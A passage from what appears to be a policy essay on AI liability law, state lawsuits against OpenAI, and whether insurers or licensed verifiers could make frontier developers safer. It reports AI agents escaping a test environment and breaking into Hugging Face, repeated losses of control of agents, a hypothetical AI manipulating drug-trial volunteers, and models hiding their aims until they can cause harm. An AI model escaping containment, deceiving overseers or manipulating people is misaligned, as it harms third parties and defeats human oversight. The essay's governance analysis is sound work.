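A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Businesses that only use or resell a model would be exempt, and a developer could not use a contract to make them cover its losses. A developer that released a model's weights (the numbers needed to run and modify it) would be strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes from any version of the model. In its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence.

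The bill does not require developers to carry insurance or hold a set amount of money. It lets victims collect the full amount from any one of the developers that built the model, which helps if a start-up has modified a model made by a much richer company. The richer company could then claim a share back from the start-up. But if one developer built the whole model, the bill does not change the asset limit. In the example, the bill could raise the value of the safety work from $75 million to at most $150 million a year.

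Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would instead protect developers from liability for critical harms. A developer would be protected if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. A critical harm is one that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model doing something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

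A merely careless developer could thus escape liability for the largest accidents but remain liable for small ones. The bill lists what a protocol must describe, such as tests and danger thresholds, but doesn't set a minimum level of safety. A modest protocol would be easier to follow. If the shield cut the chance of liability from 50 to 5 percent, the safety work in the example would be worth only $7.5 million a year to the developer.

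OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses, and warned against inconsistent state rules, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Published protocols could make developers more careful even without liability, because outsiders could check them, but this benefit doesn't depend on shielding developers from liability.

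Illinois later passed a law that requires disclosure but contains no shield. Senate Bill 3444 missed several committee deadlines, and on May 22, 2026 the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report dangerous incidents and hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

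Illinois' new law lets the state's attorney general seek up to $3 million per violation but gives private citizens no new right to sue, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. A $3 million penalty is small compared with a $30 billion judgment, but the state can impose it for a missing audit before any disaster happens.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

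At least 12 states have sued OpenAI since June 2026. Most of the suits rely on consumer protection law and concern what ChatGPT does to its users, especially children.

| State | Filed in 2026 | Main legal basis | What the state wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June | Consumer protection | Court orders, including a ban on developing new models without independent safeguards and approval |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | October | Consumer protection | Civil penalties and an end to misleading safety claims |
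| Texas | October | Deceptive trade practices | Civil penalties and court orders |
| California | November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Civil penalties, surrender of profits and changes to business practices |
| Oregon | November | Trade practices, negligence, unjust enrichment and public nuisance | At least $2.035 billion, plus civil penalties |

In September a federal judge returned Florida's case against OpenAI to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month the state's attorney general asked for a temporary order against the company (WLRN, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). The eight October suits are also in state courts, each in a different state (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). By early December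 there were no reports of a court deciding whether OpenAI was liable in any of the states' cases.

OpenAI says it has added protections for young users and wants to help states write rules for the whole industry, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). It gave Texas a similar answer, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

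California's suit is the most relevant to long-horizon safety because it concerns the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

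The penalties could be small. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant and says in its complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, and surrendering profits could cost the defendants far more. An order to change how it tests models would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than a fine of that kind.

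Oregon has come closest to stating what a developer owes for harm done. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that the state is seeking at least $2.035 billion for injury it attributes to negligence and public nuisance, a sum that reflects the number of children in the state who use ChatGPT or have access to it. Oregon has a little over 1 percent of the American population, so awards at the same rate per resident across the country would exceed $150 billion. The state has not yet proved any of its claims, but the sum illustrates how claims for harm that is modest in each place could together exhaust a company's assets when many plaintiffs sue over the same product.

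### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that when a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked a catastrophe, the developer should pay punitive damages for that risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to find volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted this. A more capable system with the same disposition might have waited for a chance to do something much worse. A court would order the developer to compensate the injured volunteers and to pay punitive damages for the larger risk.

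The example of the $30 billion developer shows how this might work. The developer would leave $70 billion of a $100 billion catastrophe unpaid. Suppose there are ten near misses for every catastrophe, the chance of a near miss is 10 percent a year, and courts add $7 billion in punitive damages for each one. The developer then expects to pay $700 million a year for near misses. Safety work that halved both risks would save it an expected $350 million a year in punitive damages and $150 million in compensation for a catastrophe. The total of $500 million equals the work's value to society, so the developer would do it.

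Punitive damages for near misses can account for a catastrophe's harm only if near misses are common, because the developer and its insurer must be able to pay each award. Weil estimates that the damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there were 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there were ten. If the most that anyone could collect were $30 billion, those limits would be $30 trillion and $300 billion. A disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, at $10 million a life, so accounting for it would require more than 300 near misses per disaster.

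OpenAI's 80 lapses in testing suggest that warnings may be frequent, but few of the lapses are known to have hurt anyone enough to support a claim. A court also can't award punitive damages if the victim doesn't sue. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", Weil's term for such cases, but Hugging Face chose not to sue.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) makes four objections. First, no court has used punitive damages in this way, and the constitutional right to due process may forbid it. Second, it may be hard to find small accidents that reliably correlate with a particular catastrophe. Third, judges and juries would estimate the danger case by case, without much of the available information, and their estimates would vary widely. Finally, such awards would be so uncertain that a developer might find it safer to invest in lawyers than in safety research.

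Uncertainty about the size of the risk is also a problem for Trout's own proposal, a government fee based partly on experts' estimates. But the fee would at least not vary between courts, and a developer would know it before training a model. The second objection is more serious for Weil's scheme. In the extended example, a developer that learned to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely would save the whole $700 million a year. An AI system that could hide its aims until it was able to do great harm might produce no near misses. Weil accepts that if warning shots turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

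### Whether developers could pay

Weil and Trout disagree about how much developers' limited assets matter, partly because they have different disasters in mind. Weil considers one that kills a million people, for which damages would be $10 trillion. Every developer is judgment-proof against a loss of that size, which is several times the stock market value of even the largest technology companies. Trout put that value in the low trillions in 2025.

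Trout asks instead whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Trout puts the net assets of each in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and their yearly revenues are similarly large. Each could probably also pay for the $100 billion harm in the example, though it might have to sell assets or borrow.

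The start-ups were in a weaker position when Trout examined them in mid-2025. OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost an estimated $5 billion. Investors valued it at $300 billion, but that is not money victims can collect. Most of a young AI company's assets are its algorithms, its brand and the knowledge of its staff. The algorithms may sell for little in a bankruptcy, and staff can leave for a rival because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Trout thought OpenAI and Anthropic might raise new money to pay a judgment, unless the accident scared investors away.

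Both companies have attracted far more capital since then. AI companies in California drew $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. That half is about $183 billion, nine times the $20 billion in Trout's test, so an unexpected judgment of that size now looks much less likely to bankrupt either company. But start-ups spend the money they raise, much of it on computing power, and it is unclear from the total how much either would have left when a judgment arrived. Smaller developers may still be unable to pay. The French company Mistral had yearly revenue of about $30 million in mid-2025, and would have been almost as judgment-proof against a $20 billion judgment as against a $100 billion one.

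In the formula, A is the amount victims could collect after the accident. This may be much less than the company was worth the day before, because an accident bad enough to produce a $100 billion claim could also drive away customers, investors and staff. A also depends on which parts of a corporate group must pay. California has sued both the OpenAI foundation and the OpenAI company, and Oregon has sued six OpenAI entities. Under the model bill, victims could pursue a parent company that manages a developer's work from day to day, but not passive investors, so they could not collect from most venture capital funds.

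Compulsory insurance would therefore affect developers differently. Suppose the developer with $30 billion had to buy another $20 billion of cover, at a premium that fell as its risk fell. With $50 billion available for victims, the safety work would be worth $250 million a year to the developer if it was sure to be held liable, and $125 million if courts held it liable half the time. Both amounts are less than the work costs. The developer would break even only if it had $30 billion of cover and was sure to be held liable.

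The same policy would not increase what victims could collect from Alphabet, which could already pay for the whole $100 billion harm. If Alphabet neglects the safety work, it is more likely because it expects to win in court or underestimates the danger. More insurance would not help if Alphabet expects to win in court, but an insurer might correct its estimate of the danger.

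## Whether insurers make the companies they insure safer

An insurer makes a developer safer only if its prices, conditions and inspections outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. Trout uses the term "net regulatory effect" for an overall improvement in safety compared with liability and self-interest alone. He has a commercial interest in the answer because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance services, although the company did not fund this research.

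The developer with $30 billion in assets can illustrate both effects. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does $30 billion of harm, and courts are sure to hold it liable. Without insurance, a safeguard that halved the chance would be worth $150 million a year to the developer (0.5 percent of $30 billion). If an insurer covered the first $20 billion for a fixed premium, the developer would lose only the last $10 billion, so the safeguard would be worth $50 million a year. If the safeguard cost $100 million a year, the developer would buy it without insurance but not with it. If the premium tracked the risk, halving the risk would lower the premium by $100 million a year, and the safeguard would again be worth $150 million.

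The same fixed-premium policy does not weaken the developer's reason to take care to avoid the $100 billion accident in the earlier example, because the developer would lose its whole $30 billion with or without the policy.

| Insurance | Value of halving the risk of a $30 billion accident | Value of halving the risk of a $100 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million a year | $150 million a year |
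| $20 billion of cover, fixed premium | $50 million a year | $150 million a year |
| $20 billion of cover, premium that tracks the risk | $150 million a year | $250 million a year |

Moral hazard is therefore worst for accidents that a company could pay for itself, and a well-priced policy helps most with those it could not. Trout also expects insurance to be most useful against catastrophes that harm third parties, and much less useful against small risks and faulty products, because customers already punish companies for those.

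An insurer can also help a developer that could pay but misjudges the danger. If the developer thought the chance of the $30 billion accident was 0.1 percent when it was really 1 percent, it would value the safeguard at $15 million without insurance. An insurer that knew the true risk would offer the $100 million discount, and the developer would then value the safeguard at $105 million, just enough to justify buying it.

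### The insurer's tools

A deductible mainly deters accidents of about its own size. In the example, a $1 billion deductible would add only $5 million a year to the value of the safeguard. The developer must also be able to pay it. American rules for underground fuel tanks address this problem by having the insurer pay the victim from the first dollar and then recover the deductible from the tank's owner (US Environmental Protection Agency [EPA], 2011).

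Insurers can base premiums on risk only if they have a measure of safety they can check at reasonable cost, and if competing insurers don't win customers by ignoring it. An annual premium also falls only once the company is safer. A company that isolates its dangerous tests better could get a discount at the next renewal, but one that starts a five-year research project would get a discount only after the project had worked.

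An insurer can make cover conditional on particular safeguards and refuse to pay if the developer drops them. To do this, it has to know which safeguards work. Refusing to pay also leaves victims without compensation, which defeats one purpose of making insurance compulsory.

Inspection avoids that problem because it comes before the accident. The insurer needs access to the developer's systems, and it needs engineers who understand what they find there. Both are easier to afford with five large clients than with five thousand small ones. If the engineers find something alarming, the insurer can refuse to renew the policy. That threat works only if the developer is not allowed to operate uninsured and no other insurer will cover it.

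Trout also lists safety research and lobbying for stricter rules. The return on research depends on how much of the market the insurer covers. In the earlier example, a $10 million project would avert $4 million of expected harm at each of five developers. An insurer that covered the losses of all five would save $20 million and fund it, but one that covered only two would save $8 million and decline. Lobbying is profitable when a new rule would reduce claims on policies the insurer has already sold, but the gain shrinks over time because premiums fall along with the risk.

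### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best measurement of how insurers' pricing affects safety comes from petrol stations. Old steel tanks corrode underground and leak fuel into groundwater, and cleaning up a serious leak can cost more than a small station is worth. In 1988 the EPA therefore required owners to show that they could pay, usually with at least $1 million of cover per leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana soon set up state funds to provide that cover. Owners typically paid about $100 per tank a year, whatever the tank's condition, and a fuel tax paid for the rest.

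By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and left owners to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares the two systems. Almost all owners used a state fund where there was one, so the comparison avoids the usual problem of different kinds of owners choosing public and private cover.

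Private insurers charged according to risk. In one company's 2004 price list, the yearly premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for one of the oldest single-walled tanks, and a past leak added 10 to 20 percent. Moving the replacement of three 25-year-old tanks forward by a year would have cost the owner roughly $2,700 but saved about $3,300 in premiums. Under a state fund, the owner would have paid the same $2,700 without any saving in premiums.

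| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, risk-priced | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61 percent |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46 percent |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49 percent |

Leaks fell everywhere as owners replaced old tanks to meet new federal standards, but they fell most in Michigan, which avoided about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites each year than Illinois did. Yin and colleagues estimate that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up. They assume that Michigan's rate would otherwise have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's did. But Michigan started with more leaks, and if its rate would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, the number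 of leaks avoided would be closer to 2,000.

About half of the extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. They removed more tanks, and more old tanks, than similar stations in the other two states. The other half came from stations that closed. Michigan's closure rate was no higher than its neighbours', but the stations that closed there had leaked more often, as one would expect if high premiums drove out the worst stations.

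The researchers doubt that privately insured owners hid more leaks, because the fine for not reporting was $11,000 a day, state inspectors visited 30 to 40 percent of Michigan's sites each year, and buyers normally tested the soil before a sale. Other explanations are harder to rule out because only one state changed its system. Something else that happened in Michigan around 1995 could explain part of the difference, and the researchers asked for the study to be repeated in nine other states that later closed their funds.

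The study also compares risk-priced insurance with flat-fee insurance. It shows that risk-priced premiums can remove moral hazard that a flat fee creates, but not that insured owners take more care than uninsured owners who face the full legal consequences. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) addresses that second comparison and concludes that insurance can produce an efficient level of care where fines cannot. Small firms escape fines by going bankrupt, and they ignore rules that tell them how to manage the risk.

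Even with safer tanks, some cleanups could go unpaid. After complaints that insurers were refusing claims, the EPA examined 25 policies from 12 insurers. All the policies offered the required amount and scope of cover, but three insurers stopped covering new leaks from a tank once it was out of use. Many tank policies also pay only for leaks that began after a set date, so an owner may have to prove when an old tank started leaking. A similar dispute could arise over an AI model trained years before its faults caused damage.

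### Inspections at nuclear plants

Fuel-tank insurers could set prices from a form listing each tank's age and material, but nuclear insurers have to send engineers. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, covers American reactors for harm to other people. According to the pool's *Engineering for Safety*, its engineers inspect plants, assess the risk for pricing and recommend ways to make accidents less likely or less damaging. They also evaluate new reactor technology and write technical guidance for plants, as the pool's *Engineering* describes.

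The pool began this work with no accident history on which to base its prices. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress written partly from the pool's own material, explains that insurers cannot calculate the chance of a nuclear catastrophe statistically and rely on professional judgment instead. Inspection was practical because the pool had a few large clients. Those clients also could not switch to a more lenient pool, because this is the only one that writes nuclear liability insurance, according to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. NEIL, a separate insurer controlled by the plants' owners, employs nuclear engineers to prevent losses among its members, according to the rating agency AM Best.

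Insurers inspect for the losses they expect to pay. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) appeared less than a year after the accident at Three Mile Island, but it dealt with workers' routine exposure. Workers' claims were becoming a more realistic source of losses for the insurance pool, so its engineers looked at how plants protected workers. This was useful, but it suggests that an AI insurer would spend much of its attention on ordinary claims unless its policy exposed it to large losses from a catastrophe.

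No one has measured how much these inspections reduced accidents. The NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, inspect the same plants, and the pool's engineers supplement their work. The nuclear case shows that insurers will inspect a dangerous technology even when they have little data on losses, but it provides much weaker evidence that insurers improve safety than the fuel tank case does.

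### Why cyber insurers had little influence

Cyber insurance is closer to AI in subject matter. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that cyber insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' exposure to attacks.

The trouble began because insurers lacked data on most attacks. State laws made companies report breaches of personal data, but companies could keep most other attacks quiet and usually did, so insurers at first sold mainly data-breach cover. Insurers later built up their own records, but attackers changed their methods. A wave of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

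Insurers also struggled to tell a careful customer from a careless one. They relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company used encryption but not whether the company had set it up properly. More thorough checks would have annoyed customers, who could go to a competitor. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, which works much like the fixed premium in the example. A company that spent more on security saved its insurer money but got little or no discount.

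Insurers also did not know which security measures to demand. They should have learned this from their own claims, but the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes preferred not to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the information helped someone sue. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers would also help customers reduce their liability rather than the danger, for example by requiring safeguards that look good in court.

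They do not compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones, so they cannot rule out a modest benefit, but they do show in detail why each of the insurer's main tools failed. They accept that insurers could do better with some AI risks, such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and common enough to count. For other AI risks, they prefer laws like California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. Such reports would also help insurers by supplying some of the data that cyber insurers lacked.

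### What separates the successes from the failures

| | Fuel tanks | Nuclear plants | Cyber attacks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the insurer see how risky a client is? | Yes, from the tank's age and material | Yes, by sending engineers | Poorly, from questionnaires | Only with access to internal tests |
| Does it know which precautions work? | Yes | Largely | Often not | For a few dangers |
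| Does it learn about past losses? | Yes, owners must report leaks | There have been very few | Many victims kept quiet | Some, but many incidents go unreported |
| Can a client move to an easier insurer? | Yes | No | Yes | It depends on the law |

Fuel-tank insurers charged for risk even though they competed with each other. In 1997 one insurer declined to cover a station with three bare steel tanks from 1975, and two others accepted it for $3,800 and $5,610 a year, three to five times what they charged for a new system. An insurer could not easily undercut such prices for long, because leaks were common enough that it would soon learn its prices were too low. At Michigan's early rate, an insurer with 1,000 stations would have seen about 65 leaks a year. An insurer of five frontier AI developers, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, would see a catastrophe only once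 every 20 years on average, so it would learn much more slowly whether its prices were too low.

For catastrophes, then, frontier AI resembles nuclear power more than fuel storage. An insurer would have a few large clients and would have to judge them by inspection rather than by counting losses. Trout draws a similar conclusion and favours a specialised insurer that covers a few major developers for catastrophes only. But nuclear engineers understood reactor failures much better than anyone understands AI models. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on how to make many AI systems safer, beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Inspectors could still check whether a developer had properly isolated a dangerous test, since that is ordinary computer security, but they could tell much less about whether a model was hiding its aims.

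### Insurers or licensed verifiers

Instead of insurers, independent verification organisations could inspect developers. These are private bodies that a government licenses to check developers' safety, and several legislatures have considered them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed letting developers volunteer for these checks in return for protection from liability when users misuse their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that turned the idea into model legislation.

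| Measure | Who uses a verifier | What certification does for the developer | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | The largest frontier developers, which must hire one | Fulfils a legal duty | Introduced in July 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Developers that choose to | Shields them from tort liability | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Connecticut's pilot | Companies that seek approval from one of up to five verifiers | Helps them in court without a complete shield | Enacted in spring 2026 |

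Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that insurers would check AI developers' safety better than licensed private verifiers would. The developer typically chooses and pays its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient if it wants repeat business. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of risky securities could choose whichever agency would rate those securities well. A government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but only if officials knew enough to judge the verifier's work. If they did, Weil points out, there would be much less reason to use private verifiers.

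An insurer that underestimates the danger pays for the mistake. It could hire the same experts a verifier would, or hire the verifier. Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but appliance buyers want the tests to be strict because they are usually the people an appliance might hurt. An AI developer's customers have much less reason to want strict tests when the people at risk are strangers.

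The case for verifiers is stronger than this comparison suggests. Ball argues that rules tied to particular models soon go out of date, and that several private bodies could try different methods at once. These bodies could also help with spillovers by passing safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also guards against lenient verifiers. It would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A verifier would get access to their staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold bad findings. The verifier would also have a reason to report weaknesses, because it would lose its licence if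 a model proved unacceptably dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

But a verifier would have little to lose except its licence and its reputation. Under the bill, no one could sue it over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be necessary, since few firms would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them.

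An insurer that underestimates a risk stands to lose its own money, but the loss may not come for years. If an insurer sold the $30 billion developer $20 billion of cover, and the chance of a full claim were 1 percent a year, the fair premium would be $200 million a year before expenses. An insurer that charged half of that to win the business would still have about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim, and would collect $1 billion in premiums over that time. Its managers might have left before anyone discovered the error. Trout lists underpricing to gain market share among the known failures of regulation by insurance.

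Insurers also have little reason to examine harm above the policy limit. The tests in the earlier example cut the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would avert $2 billion of expected harm but save an insurer with a $20 billion limit only $20 million in expected claims. By contrast, a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to weigh all the harm from the catastrophe against the model's benefits, regardless of who paid for it.

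Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake in such extreme cases than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums do not reflect. But he objects to licensing verifiers because the government lacks the expertise, and this oversight would need the same expertise. His better argument is that tight security, containment and close monitoring reduce both insurable and uninsurable losses. This is true of a model that escapes during a test, but less so of one that behaves well until it can do enormous damage.

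Verification and insurance can work together, and Weil thinks an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could connect them. An insurer could then require a developer to hand over the verifier's full report as a condition of cover. The published version would be less useful to the insurer, since the developer could remove trade secrets and details of its safeguards. The verifier would still examine the largest dangers, and the developer would pay a higher premium if the report was bad.

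### What an insurer would have checked at OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of these arguments because it involved failures that an inspector could have looked for. Before agreeing to cover hacking tests with reduced safeguards, a competent insurer would have asked whether outsiders had tried to break the test environment's isolation, who had to approve the weaker safeguards, and what extra barriers replaced them. It would also have asked whether anyone watched the agents while they ran and could stop them quickly, and requested a list of earlier lapses.

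An ordinary annual policy might have missed all this. Weil would base premiums on the computing power used to train a model, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer deploys it. A new training run or the release of a model's weights would trigger a new assessment, but a dangerous test inside the company would do so only if the policy named such tests. The FRONTIER Act is clearer, since it would require a verifier to examine a developer's internal use of its models as well as their release. But it defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident, and a verifier might have decided that the test fell below that level.

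The break-in would probably have cost an insurer nothing in claims, since Hugging Face did not sue and its request for $100 million of computing power would fall well within a $1 billion deductible. But the insurer could still have raised the premium. If it had sold $20 billion of cover and the break-in had led it to raise its estimate of the yearly chance of a full claim from 1 percent to 2 percent, the fair premium would have risen by $200 million a year. OpenAI could have avoided some of that increase by showing that it had fixed the problem. Without insurance, a near miss costs a developer money only if someone sues or a regulator steps in. However, an insurer can react only to lapses it learns about, and OpenAI was slow to trace this one.

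## Whether catastrophic AI risk can be priced and covered

The chances of 1 and 2 percent in that example were assumptions. A real insurer would have to estimate them from very little evidence and then decide whether to sell the policy.

### What makes a risk insurable

House fires are easy to insure because there are millions of houses, a fire in one town does not make a fire in another more likely, and insurers have long records of how often houses burn. Trout takes a list of such conditions from a guide for American insurance regulators. The Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner published a longer list in 1982, which also includes the size of the largest possible loss.

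| Condition | Why insurers want it | Catastrophic harm from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar, independent risks | Each year's claims stay close to the average | There are only a few frontier developers, and they use similar methods |
| Measurable odds | The premium depends on them | There are no past catastrophes to count |
| A bounded loss | The insurer can hold enough money to pay | Only the policy limit bounds the claim |
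| Accidental loss | Nobody can choose to cause a claim | True of a model that escapes, but not of a terrorist who uses one |
| A definite time, place and cause | The insurer can tell which policy should pay | Clear for a break-in, unclear for slow or diffuse harm |
| An affordable premium | Customers will buy the policy | Likely for the largest developers, doubtful for small ones |

A risk that fails some of these conditions can still be insured. Nuclear power fails several of them, and American insurers have covered it since the 1950s. Trout notes that "insurability" depends heavily on how much risk insurers are willing to take.

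Ordinary AI losses also fit the criteria for insurability poorly. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, applied Berliner's nine criteria to generative AI in October 2025. Generative AI failed three, had significant problems with five and passed one. Two of the failures were the size of the largest possible loss and insurers' ignorance of how their customers use AI. CSIS gives the third as the average loss in one place and the frequency of losses in another, and either would be a reasonable objection. Losses vary widely in size. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

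Insurers are now collecting records of such losses, but the records may not help much with catastrophes. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominates reported AI incidents and that lawsuits mostly concern intellectual property. Insurers could learn very little from even a large number of copyright claims about the chance that a model escapes or helps someone make a weapon.

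Harms that take years to appear are also hard to insure. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s and sued decades later, when insurers still owed money under policies from the years of exposure. An insurer can avoid these late claims by covering only claims made while the policy is in force. But a developer with such a policy would lose its protection against harm from an old model as soon as the insurer declined to renew.

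### Why a shared model undermines pooling

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a $10 million loss. Claims will average $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, $200 million will be enough to pay every claim in more than 99.8 percent of years.

Now suppose that all 1,000 businesses rely on the same model, and that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a fault in that model that hits all of them at once. Claims still average $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It needs 50 times as much money to be sure of paying. If investors want 8 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the premium rises.

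| | Independent losses | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money needed for a bad year | $200 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly charge for that money, at 8 percent | $16 million | $800 million |
| Total premiums, before expenses | $116 million | $900 million |
| Premium as a share of cover | 1.2 percent | 9 percent |

If only a tenth of each customer's risk came from a fault in the shared model, the insurer would still face a claim of about $10 billion once in 1,000 years. Insurers often plan for the worst loss they expect in 100 or 250 years, so one that did this might set nothing aside for the shared fault.

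Developers' contracts shift such losses towards their customers' insurers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to what that customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to CSIS, and other developers offer similar terms. If a fault in a model cost thousands of businesses more than that, most would claim on their own insurance. *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

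Insurers have survived failures that hit many policyholders at once. In 2024, a failure at the security company CrowdStrike cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, by the estimates Trout cites, without a large rise in premiums. But cyber policies have low limits and many exclusions for catastrophes, which limited insurers' losses.

A policy that covers the developer itself avoids part of this problem, because its limit caps the insurer's loss however many victims there are. Suppose an insurer sold $20 billion of cover to each of five developers, and each had a 1 percent chance of a full claim each year. If the accidents were independent, two or more would happen in the same year about once in 1,000 years. But if all five developers had copied the same flawed training method, criminals who discovered the flaw could cause five claims at once, totaling $100 billion.

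### The market in late 2026

OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. Specialist AI policies usually cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and Munich Re's limit is $50 million. By contrast, a large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for its property.

George Lewin-Smith, the head of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies would like to buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Kalinich agrees that insurers do not yet have enough capacity for frontier developers.

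Testudo and Aon both do business in this market, but Anthropic, a potential buyer, has come to a similar view. It warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The warning alone would be weak evidence, because companies have good reason to list every conceivable risk before they sell shares, but it is consistent with the size of the policies that insurers have sold.

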